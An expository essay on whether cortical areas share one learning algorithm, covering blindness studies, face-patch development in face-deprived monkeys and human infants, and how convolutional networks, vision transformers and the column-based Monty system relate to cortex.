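Brain scans of blind people suggest that one area of cortex can do another's work. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, locate sounds, listen to speech or do arithmetic. When they listen to speech, it responds more strongly to meaningful words than to meaningless ones, and to complicated sentences than to simple ones. When they do arithmetic, its activity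 varies with the difficulty of the problem.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is a better test than a brain scan of whether an area is necessary for a task, because it briefly disrupts the cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull. A scan shows only that the area is active. Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment in which TMS over the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille, compared with pulses delivered into the air. In another experiment, TMS over V1 impaired blind people's processing of word meanings.

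This is the best evidence that blind people use their visual cortex for touch and language, but it has weaknesses. The effects of repeated pulses spread to other parts of the brain, so the experimenters may have disrupted more than V1. Pulses over visual cortex also disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand did. Makin and Krakauer consider this suspicious, because visual cortex should not matter more for touch than touch cortex does. The stimulation may have interfered with understanding words rather than with feeling the dots.

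Researchers explain the results in two ways. One is that an area keeps its usual job but does it with another sense. In blind people, for instance, a visual area that normally detects motion responds to moving sounds and touches. The other is that the cortex is "cognitively pluripotent", meaning a young area can take on almost any job, depending on its connections and experience. Language and arithmetic are harder to explain the first way, since neither is much like seeing.

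If the second explanation is right and flexibility is greatest early in life, visual cortex should take on more new work in people blind from birth than in people who lost their sight as adults. Xiao and colleagues report this pattern for spoken language and arithmetic. However, an area that responds to the identity of voices can develop even in people who lose their sight later.

Some of V1's original organization also survives. In brain scans of people blind from early in life, and even of people born without eyes, activity in V1 and its neighbours is correlated in a pattern that matches the normal map of the visual field. The map's broad layout therefore doesn't require vision, and may not require retinal waves either. Activity in blind people's visual cortex is also more closely correlated with activity in language areas and in frontal areas that control attention than it is in sighted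 people. These correlations don't show that new fibres have grown between the areas.

### Are these new jobs or old abilities?

Makin and Krakauer argue that cortical areas do not reorganize at any age. They count an area as reorganized only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it does not perform in a normal brain, and thereby contributes to behavior. In their view, no known case meets all three conditions, and experience usually just strengthens existing abilities.

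One example comes from the touch cortex of mice. After a small stroke destroyed the barrel (the patch of cortex) for one whisker, no new neurons in the neighbouring barrels started responding to that whisker, although researchers had expected them to. A few neurons there had responded to it all along, and they responded more strongly if the researchers plucked out the other whiskers, which forced the mouse to rely on that one.

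Their example from deaf cats is closer to blindness. Deaf cats are better than hearing cats at noticing motion and at locating things at the edge of their vision. Researchers can briefly switch off a small area of cortex by cooling it. When they cooled an auditory area that normally locates sounds, deaf cats lost their advantage in locating things by sight. Cooling another auditory area removed their advantage in detecting motion. Cooling A1 affected neither ability. The areas that helped with vision therefore did much the same job as before, and some of their neurons respond to vision even in hearing cats.

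Makin and Krakauer also point to children who had dense cataracts from birth and gained sight after surgery, some as late as age 12. These children could see something immediately and were fooled by common visual illusions. If their visual cortex had fully switched to other work, neither should have been possible at first. But some light may have passed through the cataracts and helped the cortex develop. Makin and Krakauer respond by citing a study in which fish developed working visual circuits without any early neural activity. Fish have no neocortex, so that study is weak evidence about children.

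They accept that the rewired ferrets are an impressive case, but they don't think A1 gained a new ability. In their view, A1 and V1 already process signals in the same general way, so A1 could handle visual input as soon as surgeons supplied it. They add that the ferrets only had to detect a light in the behavioral test, which didn't require using the new map of angles. The gratings test required a little more than detection, but it tested the width of the stripes, not their angle. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* gives their view some support, since it reports that some neurons in normal ferrets' auditory cortex respond to visual stimuli.

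In their reply, Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable standard for reorganization in the strict sense, but they doubt that stronger existing inputs could explain why blind people's visual cortex responds to the difficulty of a task or the structure of a sentence. Makin and Krakauer had already objected that experiments on such complex tasks leave many other explanations open. For example, a subject who finds a sentence hard may also pay more attention, and attention could raise activity in visual cortex even if that area does not process grammar. Xiao and colleagues still use the word "reorganization", but only to describe when an area becomes active and which other areas it works with.

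Part of this dispute depends on the definition. If all cortical areas ran exactly the same algorithm, A1 could never acquire a new computation, however much its job changed, so it would fail Makin and Krakauer's second condition because the cortex was uniform. Their explanation of the ferrets is a limited version of the claim that cortex is uniform, since it holds that two sensory areas can apply the same operations to different signals.

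The results from deaf cats and blind people are also weaker evidence about uniformity than they seem. In the ferrets, surgery brought a rich new set of signals to A1 at the start of life. A deaf cat's A1 gets no such input, so it may do nothing for vision because too few visual signals reach it, even if it could process them. The evidence against large changes after injury is good, but it may reflect how hard it is to change the brain's long-distance wiring, not what each area could learn with different wiring.

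### What each version of uniformity would let an engineer copy

The strongest version of uniformity is that any area could do any other area's work if it had the right inputs and outputs from an early age. If this is true, an engineer could work out one small circuit and its learning rule, make many copies, and connect them according to the brain's plan. The ferret experiments are the best support for this version, but they only replaced one sense's input with another's, and the resulting map was imperfect. Makin and Krakauer note that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex. That area matters more for AGI than A1, because people need it for planning.

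A more modest version fits the evidence better. Cortical areas share a circuit plan, and genes adjust it by degrees in each area, for instance by changing how many synapses form, when they form and how thick each layer grows. Qian and colleagues found gradual changes across most of the cortex, as we would expect from this version, although some differences are sharp, as in V1.

An engineer could still copy the shared circuit, but would also need the settings for each area. That may not be much information. If each of 200 areas had 20 settings of 8 bits, the full list would take

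200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 bits

or 4 kilobytes, which would easily fit in a genome. Finding the right values could take much longer than storing them, because the settings may work only in combination. An engineer could measure some of them in brains and search for the rest by training many versions of the system.

The sensory areas might instead share one design while the frontal areas use another, and the experiments on sensory cortex can't rule this out. In that case, an engineer who had successfully copied V1 would have a good system for processing images or sounds, but would have to study the prefrontal cortex separately before copying how people plan. Byrnes's practical claim, that understanding one area would take a researcher most of the way to understanding the others, would hold within each group of areas but not between them.

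## Where areas for faces, words and places come from

Adults have patches of visual cortex that respond much more strongly to one category, such as faces, places or written words, than to others. These patches are several stages beyond V1, in areas where neurons respond to whole objects rather than edges. Each kind of patch lies in nearly the same position in almost everyone, and Marcus counted regularities like this among his reasons for thinking that humans inherit specialized mental faculties. If any part of the visual cortex has inherited detectors for high-level categories, these patches are the obvious place to look.

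The word patches are a problem for Marcus's argument. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, and until recently most of them couldn't read, so evolution has had no time to build a reading area. Yet Weiler's Stanford University article *Bridging nature and nurture* reports that reading activates nearly identical patches in almost every reader. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) point out in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* that monkeys can also acquire patches for artificial symbols through training, and that patches for unnatural categories form in predictable places, just as patches for natural ones do.

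So an area can have a fixed position without any inherited content. Faces might still be a special case, because primates have been looking at them for tens of millions of years. The cortex could have evolved an innate face detector, while its ability to recognize words is learned.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

To test whether face patches need experience, Arcaro and colleagues raised three macaques that never saw a face in everyday life. The people who fed and played with them wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could hear and smell them. The three had toys and moving, fur-covered dummies, and they seemed lively and curious. When the monkeys were five to seven months old, the researchers began showing them pictures of faces, hands and objects in a brain scanner. They did the same with four control monkeys that had grown up among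 other monkeys.

Even normally raised macaques have no face patches at birth. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes repeated scans of four infants that lived with their mothers. Their patches emerged gradually over the first five or six months. By 200 days, normally raised monkeys have four or five patches along a deep groove in the side of the brain, in a region called inferotemporal cortex. The three monkeys that had never seen faces had weak and variable responses there, or none.

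Arcaro and colleagues also checked whether the weak responses formed a stable pattern. For each monkey, they mapped how much more strongly each spot responded to faces than to objects, then compared the maps from different sessions. The average correlation between sessions was 0.86 in the controls and 0.66 in the deprived monkeys, but some of this consistency came from spots that preferred objects. Without those spots, the correlation was 0.72 in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, so the deprived monkeys had no stable preference for faces anywhere in the region.

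The rest of their visual cortex seemed normal. They had patches for bodies and places in the usual positions, and strong patches for hands, which they had seen every day. On average, 311 cubic millimetres of cortex responded more to hands than to objects in the deprived monkeys, compared with 202 in the controls, though with so few animals this difference could be due to chance. The hand patches were mostly deep in the groove, where the controls also had them, so hands had probably not taken over the cortex that normally responds to faces.

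These results are strong for such a small experiment because the same difference appeared in every animal. However, the researchers knew which monkeys had seen faces, and the deprived monkeys saw some pictures of faces during the tests.

One could object that the monkeys were born with a face area that disappeared without use. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found a face patch in a newborn, and that an inherited area that needs experience to survive is hard to distinguish from a learned one. They call this version of the idea of inherited categories "essentially unfalsifiable." That goes too far, since finding a face patch in a monkey that had never seen a face would support the idea. But the objection works only if the inherited area is too faint for the scanner to detect at birth.

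According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review that describes the same experiment, the monkeys' face areas remained weaker than normal even after the animals had lived with faces. The timing of experience therefore seems to matter for face areas, as it does for motion in ferret V1.

### A map that exists before the patches

If learning creates the patches, something has to explain why they form in the same places. *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2017) examined this question in two newborn macaques, aged 10 and 18 days. Pictures produced almost no measurable response in the monkeys' cortex outside V1, so the researchers instead scanned their spontaneous brain activity while they rested in the dark.

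They divided V1 into eight bands, from the center of the visual field outward. For each spot in the later visual areas, they found the band whose activity it followed most closely. This produced a map of the visual field that extended into inferotemporal cortex. When the monkeys were over a year and a half old, the researchers mapped the same areas directly by showing them moving patterns. The two maps differed by 2.2 degrees on average, across the part of the visual field within 10 degrees of its center.

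In both newborns, the spot that would later become one of the main face patches followed the central band most closely. This suggests why face patches form where they do. Monkeys look straight at faces, so images of faces fall mostly on the center of the retina. Landscapes and rooms also fill the edges of the visual field. If each part of the cortex learns to detect whatever it receives most often, the part for central vision will come to detect faces and the part for peripheral vision, places. People also look straight at words, so the same explanation could cover reading.

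The map may also bias cortex toward certain shapes. In adult monkeys, cortex for central vision responds more to fine detail and curved contours, while cortex for peripheral vision responds more to coarser detail and longer, straighter lines. Faces have many curves, and scenes have more straight lines and corners. Arcaro and Livingstone found the bias toward fine detail in one monkey at 110 days, well before face patches appear. They found the bias toward curves in another monkey at 186 days, about when face patches first form, so it is less certain that this bias precedes the patches.

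Fibres grow too slowly for the monkeys to have built the map in 10 days of seeing, so it must have begun to form before birth. Genes could have produced it with or without help from spontaneous activity, and the scans can't show which. Either way, the map would take far less genetic information than a detailed template of a face.

### How monkeys could prefer faces without face patches

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the one with the masks. In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months, then showed them photographs. The monkeys preferred human and monkey faces to other things, and they could tell individual faces of both species apart. Sugita concluded that monkeys have an ability to process faces that doesn't depend on experience.

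Arcaro and colleagues got a different result when they let their monkeys look freely at pictures. In 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands, all four controls looked more at the faces, while all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues also dispute Sugita's reading of his own data, reporting that his deprived monkeys looked more at faces than at objects on average, but that neither this difference nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. That weakens Sugita's conclusion but doesn't refute it, since a real preference can fail to reach significance in a small experiment.

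Other researchers still agree with Sugita. The review *Face processing in animal models* cites further evidence for a crude inherited representation of faces from work on three-week-old rhesus monkeys that had never seen one. *Experience-dependent changes in the development of face preferences in infant rhesus monkeys* reports that, from birth, infants preferred the faces of their own species to those of other species, although this preference later reversed.

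Both experiments can be right, because a monkey could prefer faces without having a patch of cortex that specializes in them. A simple detector in its brainstem could turn its eyes toward anything with roughly the pattern of a face. The timing may also matter. Arcaro and colleagues didn't show their deprived monkeys any pictures of faces until the monkeys were 90 days old and had learned that hands were the most interesting things around them. An early preference for faces could have faded by then. The difference in species may matter as well, since Sugita's monkeys were Japanese macaques and the others were rhesus macaques.

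Byrnes could easily accept a face detector in the brainstem. It would direct the animal's eyes toward faces, giving the cortex plenty of examples to learn from. Sugita's later results are consistent with this. After the deprivation, each monkey saw only human faces or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon became good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen, but had great difficulty regaining the ability with the other species.

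### How early human babies respond to faces

Researchers cannot keep human babies from seeing faces, so they try to scan them as early as possible. This is difficult because a baby has to lie still in a noisy scanner while awake. The results have changed as the samples have grown. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* analyzed six infants and found no region that responded more to faces or places than to objects.

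*Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) combined two sets of brain scans, covering 65 infants aged 2.6 to 9.6 months. During the scans, the infants watched short films of faces, bodies, toys and landscapes. An earlier analysis of many of the same scans had reported a stronger response to faces in the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain. The new analysis also examined three other areas.

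The researchers used one part of each baby's data to choose the most face-responsive spots and another part to measure how those spots responded, so that they wouldn't mistake noise for a preference. All four areas responded significantly more strongly to faces than to bodies, objects or scenes. In the youngest group, aged two to five months, this was true of three areas: the fusiform face area; an area on the side of the brain that responds to expressions and voices; and the medial prefrontal cortex, which in adults responds to people's social qualities. The exception was the occipital face area, which is nearer V1 and seems to handle parts of faces.

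This order is odd if babies learn to see faces by first learning their parts. Saxe and Kosakowski (2025) reviewed such scans, together with studies that measured blood flow with infrared light, in *Origins of Face Responses in the Human Cortex*. They concluded that face responses appear early and at about the same time in several regions, instead of spreading slowly forward from the back of the brain. They think these responses may be social from the start.

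Only 33 of the 65 infants had enough good data for the measurements in particular areas, which gave the most important results. The youngest group also covers a wide range of ages for such a young brain. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* reports scalp-electrode measurements in which responses to faces appeared only after four months. That experiment tested 17 infants aged three to four months and 14 aged four to six months. Babies between four and five months old might therefore account for much of the preference in Kosakowski and colleagues' youngest group. The methods also differ. Scalp electrodes can miss a small active patch, and a rapid series of still pictures may interest a baby less than a film.

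*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that avoids the problem of mixed ages, because all the babies were about two months old. The team recruited 130 babies and kept them watching pictures for 15 to 20 minutes, according to Trinity College Dublin's *I see a rubber duck* (2026). The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* describes scans from 101 of these babies and from 17 adults. Forty-four of the babies repeated the task at nine months. Everyone saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, such as cats, birds, trees and shopping carts.

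The researchers compared whole patterns of activity instead of looking for a patch that responds more to one category. In cortex on the underside of the brain, pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns than pictures from different categories, even at two months. The babies' patterns also correlated with those of adults, slightly more at nine months than at two. But an area on the side of the brain that handles shape showed no sign of categories at two months. Rhodri Cusack, who led the laboratory, suggests that categories may not appear in this area until babies can reach for things and hold them.

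These babies had categories in their cortex far earlier than most researchers expected. They had already been seeing for two months, though, and could have learned the categories in that time, so the finding doesn't show that they inherited them. Three pictures of cats also look more like one another than like a shopping cart, so a cortex that only compared shapes would group many of the pictures correctly. O'Doherty herself asks whether babies who can distinguish a cat from other things know what a cat is.

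*The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* reports that babies aged two to nine months, who cannot yet move around by themselves, already have brain regions that respond selectively to scenes. These regions can therefore form without independent movement, but the babies had already seen plenty of rooms while being carried.

### Why some random units prefer faces

Even a preference for faces in an animal that had never seen one would not prove that genes specified a face detector. A simple calculation with random weights shows why. Suppose we describe each picture by two numbers, one for how many curves it contains and one for how many straight lines. A face scores 0.8 for curves and 0.2 for straight lines, and a street scores 0.2 and 0.8. A unit with weights w₁ and w₂ then responds as follows:

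response to the face = 0.8w₁ + 0.2w₂

response to the street = 0.2w₁ + 0.8w₂

If we choose each weight at random between 0 and 1, half of all units will respond more strongly to the face. A unit will respond at least twice as strongly to the face when w₂ is less than two-sevenths of w₁, which happens for one unit in seven. About 143 of 1,000 random units would therefore look like face detectors, although nobody gave them any information about faces.

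These units would respond to a dinner plate exactly as they do to the face if the plate also scored 0.8 for curves and 0.2 for straight lines. Experimenters can detect such units by testing them on many other objects, and Kosakowski and colleagues compared faces with hands, feet and toys, some of which are also curved. Random units would also be scattered through the network, whereas the brain's face cells form patches in predictable places. And an untrained network may still contain inherited information in its architecture. The example shows only that a preference for faces is not enough to infer a gene program for them.

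Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran an artificial version of the mask experiment in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on pictures that contained no faces. The network could still distinguish faces from other objects and from one another without a significant loss of accuracy. It also developed units that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, though these were less specialized than the units in a network trained with faces. Features learned from other objects were evidently useful for faces too.

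The apparent conflict with the monkey result may come from a difference in measurement. Xu and colleagues could examine single units, whereas a scanner averages the activity of many neurons in each cubic millimetre and could have missed scattered neurons that preferred faces in the deprived monkeys. The monkeys' inferotemporal cortex did respond to faces, but less than it responded to hands or objects. Experience may therefore matter more for gathering face cells into a patch than for producing the first ones. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys that had never seen a face would test this.

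### Connections at birth

Human newborns have a layout much like the one in the two newborn monkeys. Weiler describes a 2025 experiment in which Emily Kubota, Kalanit Grill-Spector and colleagues scanned sleeping infants, from birth to six months old, to trace bundles of nerve fibres in their brains. The researchers couldn't yet see where a baby's word area would be, so they took the positions of these areas in adults and used the folds and landmarks of each baby's brain to find the matching spots.

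From birth, the regions that usually become face and word areas had more connections to cortex for central vision, while those that usually become place areas had more connections to cortex for peripheral vision. This pattern lasted into adulthood, although the strength of many connections changed.

These connections in a newborn's future word area must exist for some reason more general than reading, which makes use of them later. Kubota calls this "an optimistic story", because an architecture that isn't tied to particular categories leaves room for flexibility. However, the researchers assumed that each baby's areas would end up where adults have them, which is true on average but may be wrong for a particular child. The scans also show only where the fibres run, not what the cells at their ends respond to.

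### Categories, connections or a biased map

Researchers have proposed three ways that genes could contribute to these areas. Genes might specify the categories themselves, so that the cortex has something like a template of a face. They might specify particular connections that make one region likely to learn about faces. Or they might supply only a general map, with its biases toward central vision and curves, from which the areas develop through learning.

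The idea that the categories are inherited fits the evidence worst. It can't explain the word area, and if it were right, the monkeys with no experience of faces should have had at least weak face patches in the normal places, but they didn't. The early responses in human babies are compatible with inherited categories, but learning could also produce them within a few months.

Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe (2018), in *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas*, suggest that infants look at faces because they enjoy interacting with people who respond to them. This interaction activates the medial prefrontal cortex, and its connections to visual areas may then guide where face areas form. The later discovery that the medial prefrontal cortex responds to faces at two to five months gives this idea some support, since those responses could only guide the face areas if they were present before the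 areas finished developing. But it doesn't show that the prefrontal activity affects visual cortex.

In reply, *Cortex Is Cortex* (Livingstone, Arcaro and Schade, 2018) argues that general principles of cortical development are enough to explain face areas. On this account, babies learn early that faces are worth looking at. Images of faces then activate the part of the map for central vision, and this activity strengthens the synapses that respond to them. Self-organization much like that in V1 then groups cells with similar preferences into a patch.

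The masked caretakers played with the monkeys every day, so the monkeys' social life mostly involved hands. If social connections alone decided what the face areas learn, we might expect hands to have taken over those areas, but they apparently didn't. This is only suggestive, because nobody measured activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex during play.

The biased map has the most evidence behind it, but it can't by itself explain why faces and words get separate patches, since both fall on central vision. It also doesn't explain why two of the monkeys' face patches lie deep in the groove, in cortex that represents an area somewhat away from the center of gaze. The account also depends on babies looking at faces very early, before they have had much chance to learn that it is rewarding. A crude detector in the brainstem would explain this early looking, and it would be a small piece of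 inherited content outside the cortex.

Byrnes argues that genes can't attach a motive directly to a concept the cortex has learned. Face patches suggest a partial exception. In a normally raised monkey, the cells that learn about faces are nearly always in the same few places, so genes could connect those places to a motive before the cells had learned anything. This would work only for categories that reliably end up in one part of the cortex, and only if the animal was raised normally. It wouldn't work for a concept such as "lots of biological descendants", which doesn't fall on any particular part of the retina.

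## Built-in structure and cortex-inspired design in AI systems

Engineers have already copied part of the visual cortex in the convolutional network, which is roughly a simplified V1 repeated in layers. For years, no other type of AI system recognized images better. Experiments on newborn animals can reveal what the cortex contains, but engineers have to build a working machine to find out which of its features are worth copying.

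### How V1 became an image classifier

Hubel and Wiesel found two main types of cell in cat V1. A simple cell responds to a bar at one angle in one place. A complex cell also prefers one angle, but responds just as strongly if the bar's position shifts a little. They concluded that a complex cell probably gets its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

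Kunihiko Fukushima turned this idea into a computer model, the Neocognitron, in 1980 (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*). Its "S-cells" apply one small grid of weights at every position in the image, and each "C-cell" combines S-cells from neighbouring positions. Each later pair of layers does the same with the output of the previous C-cells, so later cells respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

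In a later model called HMAX, a C-cell passes on the largest of its inputs. If four neighbouring S-cells respond to a vertical bar with strengths of 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the C-cell's output is 0.9. When the bar moves one place to the right, the responses become 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and the output is still 0.9.

Fukushima's network learned from unlabelled images by local rules. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues kept the shared weights but trained them with backpropagation, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). Their network could read handwritten digits. The approach became popular in 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, easily beat its rivals at sorting photographs from the ImageNet collection into a thousand categories. Lindsay concludes that the features neuroscientists had found in the visual system could support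 vision all along, but needed a suitable learning algorithm and enough data.

Engineers took the architecture of convolutional networks from the cortex, but they took the learning rule, backpropagation, from elsewhere. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, point out that several facts of neurobiology conflict with attempts to explain how neurons could carry out backpropagation. Byrnes hopes to get a learning algorithm from the cortex, so the success of convolutional networks supports his plan only indirectly.

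Convolutional networks are also only a loose copy of the visual system. *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, calls their shared weights a crude approximation of the visual system's layout. A convolutional network processes every part of an image the same way, whereas the human eye sees fine detail only in an area about the size of a fingernail at arm's length.

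The fruit fly's visual system is much closer to a convolutional network. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's optic lobe as about as literal an example as biology could produce. Its columns form a regular hexagonal grid, and the neurons of one type, repeated across the columns, act like one filter applied across the image. The connections don't seem to depend on visual experience, since flies raised in darkness show only subtle changes in visual behavior, although spontaneous activity before the fly emerges may help form them. A genome can evidently produce something like weight sharing by giving each cell type one wiring rule and repeating it in every column. Flies have no cortex, so this doesn't establish how V1 gets its filters, but it shows that evolution can build a useful convolutional network with little or no visual experience.

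### Vision transformers

The transformer came from language processing, where it works on a sequence of words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. They cut each image into square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and gave the lists to the transformer as if they were words.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 produces 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In each layer, the transformer compares every patch with every other and calculates how much each should contribute. The new value for a patch is then a weighted average:

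new value = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₉₆v₁₉₆

Here v₁ to v₁₉₆ are values calculated from the patches, and the shares a₁ to a₁₉₆ add up to 1. The shares depend on what is in the image, so a patch in one corner can use information from the opposite corner in the first layer. In a convolutional layer with a 3 by 3 filter, an output can use information only from its immediate surroundings.

The vision transformer has some built-in structure. It cuts the image into patches, which keeps nearby pixels together, and processes every patch with the same weights. But its position embeddings start out with no information about where each patch was in the image, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours.

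Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on three collections of labelled images. With the smallest, ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, and a large transformer did worse than a smaller one. With 14 million images, the large and small transformers were about equal. The larger transformer showed its full advantage only with 303 million images, and at that scale the transformers overtook the convolutional networks.

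Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, suspected that convolutional networks had performed worse partly because they had been trained on less data with less computing power. They trained a series of these networks on about four billion images. The table combines results from the two papers.

| Network | Type | Images in first round of training | Accuracy on ImageNet |
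|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | transformer | 14 million | 85.3% |
| BiT-L | convolutional | 303 million | 87.5% |
| ViT-Large | transformer | 303 million | 87.8% |
| ViT-Huge | transformer | 303 million | 88.6% |
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | about 4 billion | 90.4% |
| ViT-G | transformer | about 3 billion | 90.5% |

In 2020 transformers seemed to need much less computing than convolutional networks, since ViT-Huge used about a quarter as much as BiT-L. By 2023 this advantage had gone. The convolutional network NFNet-F7+ took about 110,000 hours to train on one core of Google's TPU chip, and Smith and colleagues estimated that ViT-G would take about 280,000 on the same chip. The comparison slightly favors NFNet-F7+, because Smith and colleagues had optimized it for this chip.

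Other research suggests that training methods accounted for much of the gap. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) notes that older convolutional networks become about as accurate as the first vision transformers when trained with modern methods. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), a redesigned convolutional network did at least as well as transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset.

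Transformers can work with still less built-in structure. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes transformers that treat every pixel as a separate item, so nothing in the network marks two pixels as neighbours. They produced better results than comparable networks that group neighbouring pixels into patches. But built-in structure can save computation even where it no longer improves accuracy. A layer has to compare 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs when an image is divided into 196 patches, and about 2.5 billion when it is treated as 50,176 separate pixels.

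Dosovitskiy and colleagues conclude that "large scale training trumps inductive bias." The later results support the narrower conclusion that, with enough images, a network can do without the structure Fukushima borrowed from V1 but performs no worse with it.

### What structure is worth when data are scarce

Zador uses a number puzzle to explain why flexible learners need more data. What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? A learner that considers only straight lines will answer 10. One that also considers curves with five adjustable numbers can fit all four points perfectly and still answer 42, for example with

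f(x) = 2x + (4/3)(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

The second part of the formula is zero at the first four places and adds 32 at the fifth. The restriction to straight lines is an inductive bias, and it is very useful when there are only four points. But if the true sequence bends, the first learner will stay wrong however many points it is given, while the second can get it right after five.

The image networks behaved in much the same way. The convolutional network's assumptions helped most when images were scarce. Because those assumptions are nearly true of photographs, they did little harm when images were plentiful. An assumption that was wrong, or true only of certain objects, would have held the network back as the data grew.

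It's hard to say which side of this line a child is on. Byrnes puts a baby's waking time by three months of age at four million seconds. At one image a second, that would be about three times as many images as ImageNet has. But each view is usually almost the same as the last and none is labeled, so most image classifiers don't use this kind of data.

Pandey (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested whether a transformer could learn from the visual experience available to a newborn chick. Experimenters raised newborn chicks in chambers that contained a single object. They then recreated the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual agent around in them, and trained transformers on the agent's simulated views. The transformers learned to recognize the object from new angles, as the chicks did, so Pandey concludes that they were no more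 data-hungry than a newborn's visual system.

This is good evidence that a transformer doesn't always need millions of different pictures. However, recognizing one object from several sides is a small part of vision. The transformers' learning rule also helped, since it used time as a teaching signal, as did some of the rules for training on retinal waves. Such a rule contains information about the world even if the architecture contains very little. Evolution could have given the cortex the same advantage without setting any of its weights.

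### Untrained networks that resemble the cortex

Researchers can also compare artificial networks with the cortex directly. They show the same pictures to an animal and to a network, then try to predict the response of each neuron from the activity of the network's units:

predicted response = c + v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ

The activities of the units are u₁ to uₙ. The researchers choose the constant c and the numbers v₁ to vₙ to fit the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, then test the prediction on others. Lindsay describes a 2014 experiment that used this method with macaques. Networks that were better at recognizing objects also predicted the neurons' responses better, and the last layer made the best predictions for inferotemporal cortex, where the face patches are. These results suggested that learning to recognize objects makes a network resemble the cortex.

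Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner studied how much of the resemblance between artificial networks and the brain comes from architecture in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025). They compared dozens of wide networks with random weights to recordings from monkeys and humans. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, certain untrained convolutional networks predicted the brain's responses almost as well as classic trained networks. A suitable architecture can therefore produce much of the resemblance before any training.

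The networks' own weights were random, but the researchers still fitted the numbers v₁ to vₙ to brain data. A wide random network computes many combinations of its inputs, and the fitting selects the useful ones, much as in Byrnes's account of random mixing. The result is compatible with his view, because cortex-like responses can evidently appear before any learning and without evolved weights.

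*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) seems at first to go further. It uses a different measure, which calculates how much the brain's responses to each pair of pictures differ, does the same for the network, and correlates the two sets of differences. For human V1, the correlation was 0.053 for an untrained convolutional network and 0.022 for a trained one.

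The difference disappeared when the researchers tested the network on images 32 pixels wide, the size they had trained it on, instead of 224 pixels wide, so it doesn't show that training made the network less like V1. Both correlations are also tiny. In inferotemporal cortex, the measure couldn't distinguish networks that recognized 10% of test images from one that recognized 75%. A network can apparently match the brain on this measure while being useless at recognition, so an engineer shouldn't rely on it to choose a design.

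*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports an experiment closer to evolution. A search program varied the architectures of convolutional networks, kept their weights random, and selected the networks that best matched brain responses. These networks matched the brain better than trained classifiers did, so a search that changes only architecture can achieve a good deal. But the program selected for resemblance to the brain, whereas natural selection favors useful behavior, so the search may have found architectures that evolution would not have favored.

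### Monty, a machine made of columns

Hawkins's Thousand Brains Theory also starts from Mountcastle's idea of a common algorithm. In this theory, each cortical column, a small unit running through the layers of the cortex, learns models of whole objects by tracking how the eye or finger moves over them. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes a plan to build AI from many copies of such a unit, and a simple first version called Monty. Numenta, Hawkins's company, has since turned the project into an independent nonprofit.

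Leadholm and colleagues published the first measurements of Monty's performance in 2025. Monty receives input from only a small patch of an object at a time, through a simulated camera that also measures distance. It calculates which way the surface faces, how it curves and what color it is. During learning, it stores these features with their positions in a coordinate system attached to the object.

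To recognize an object, Monty begins with every stored point that could match what it first sees. Each point, together with the rotation of the object that would make it fit, is one hypothesis. When the camera moves, Monty works out where it should now be on the object under each hypothesis and compares the stored features with what it sees. Hypotheses that predict well gain evidence, and the others fall behind. Monty stops when

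evidence for the best hypothesis − evidence for any other > threshold

or when it has taken 500 steps. If it needs to decide between a mug and a soup can, it lines up its two models and finds the point on the mug that is farthest from any point on the can. This point is on the handle, so Monty looks there next. Several copies of the learning module can also share their evidence, which reduces the need to move.

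Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects. It had seen each one at 14 rotations.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
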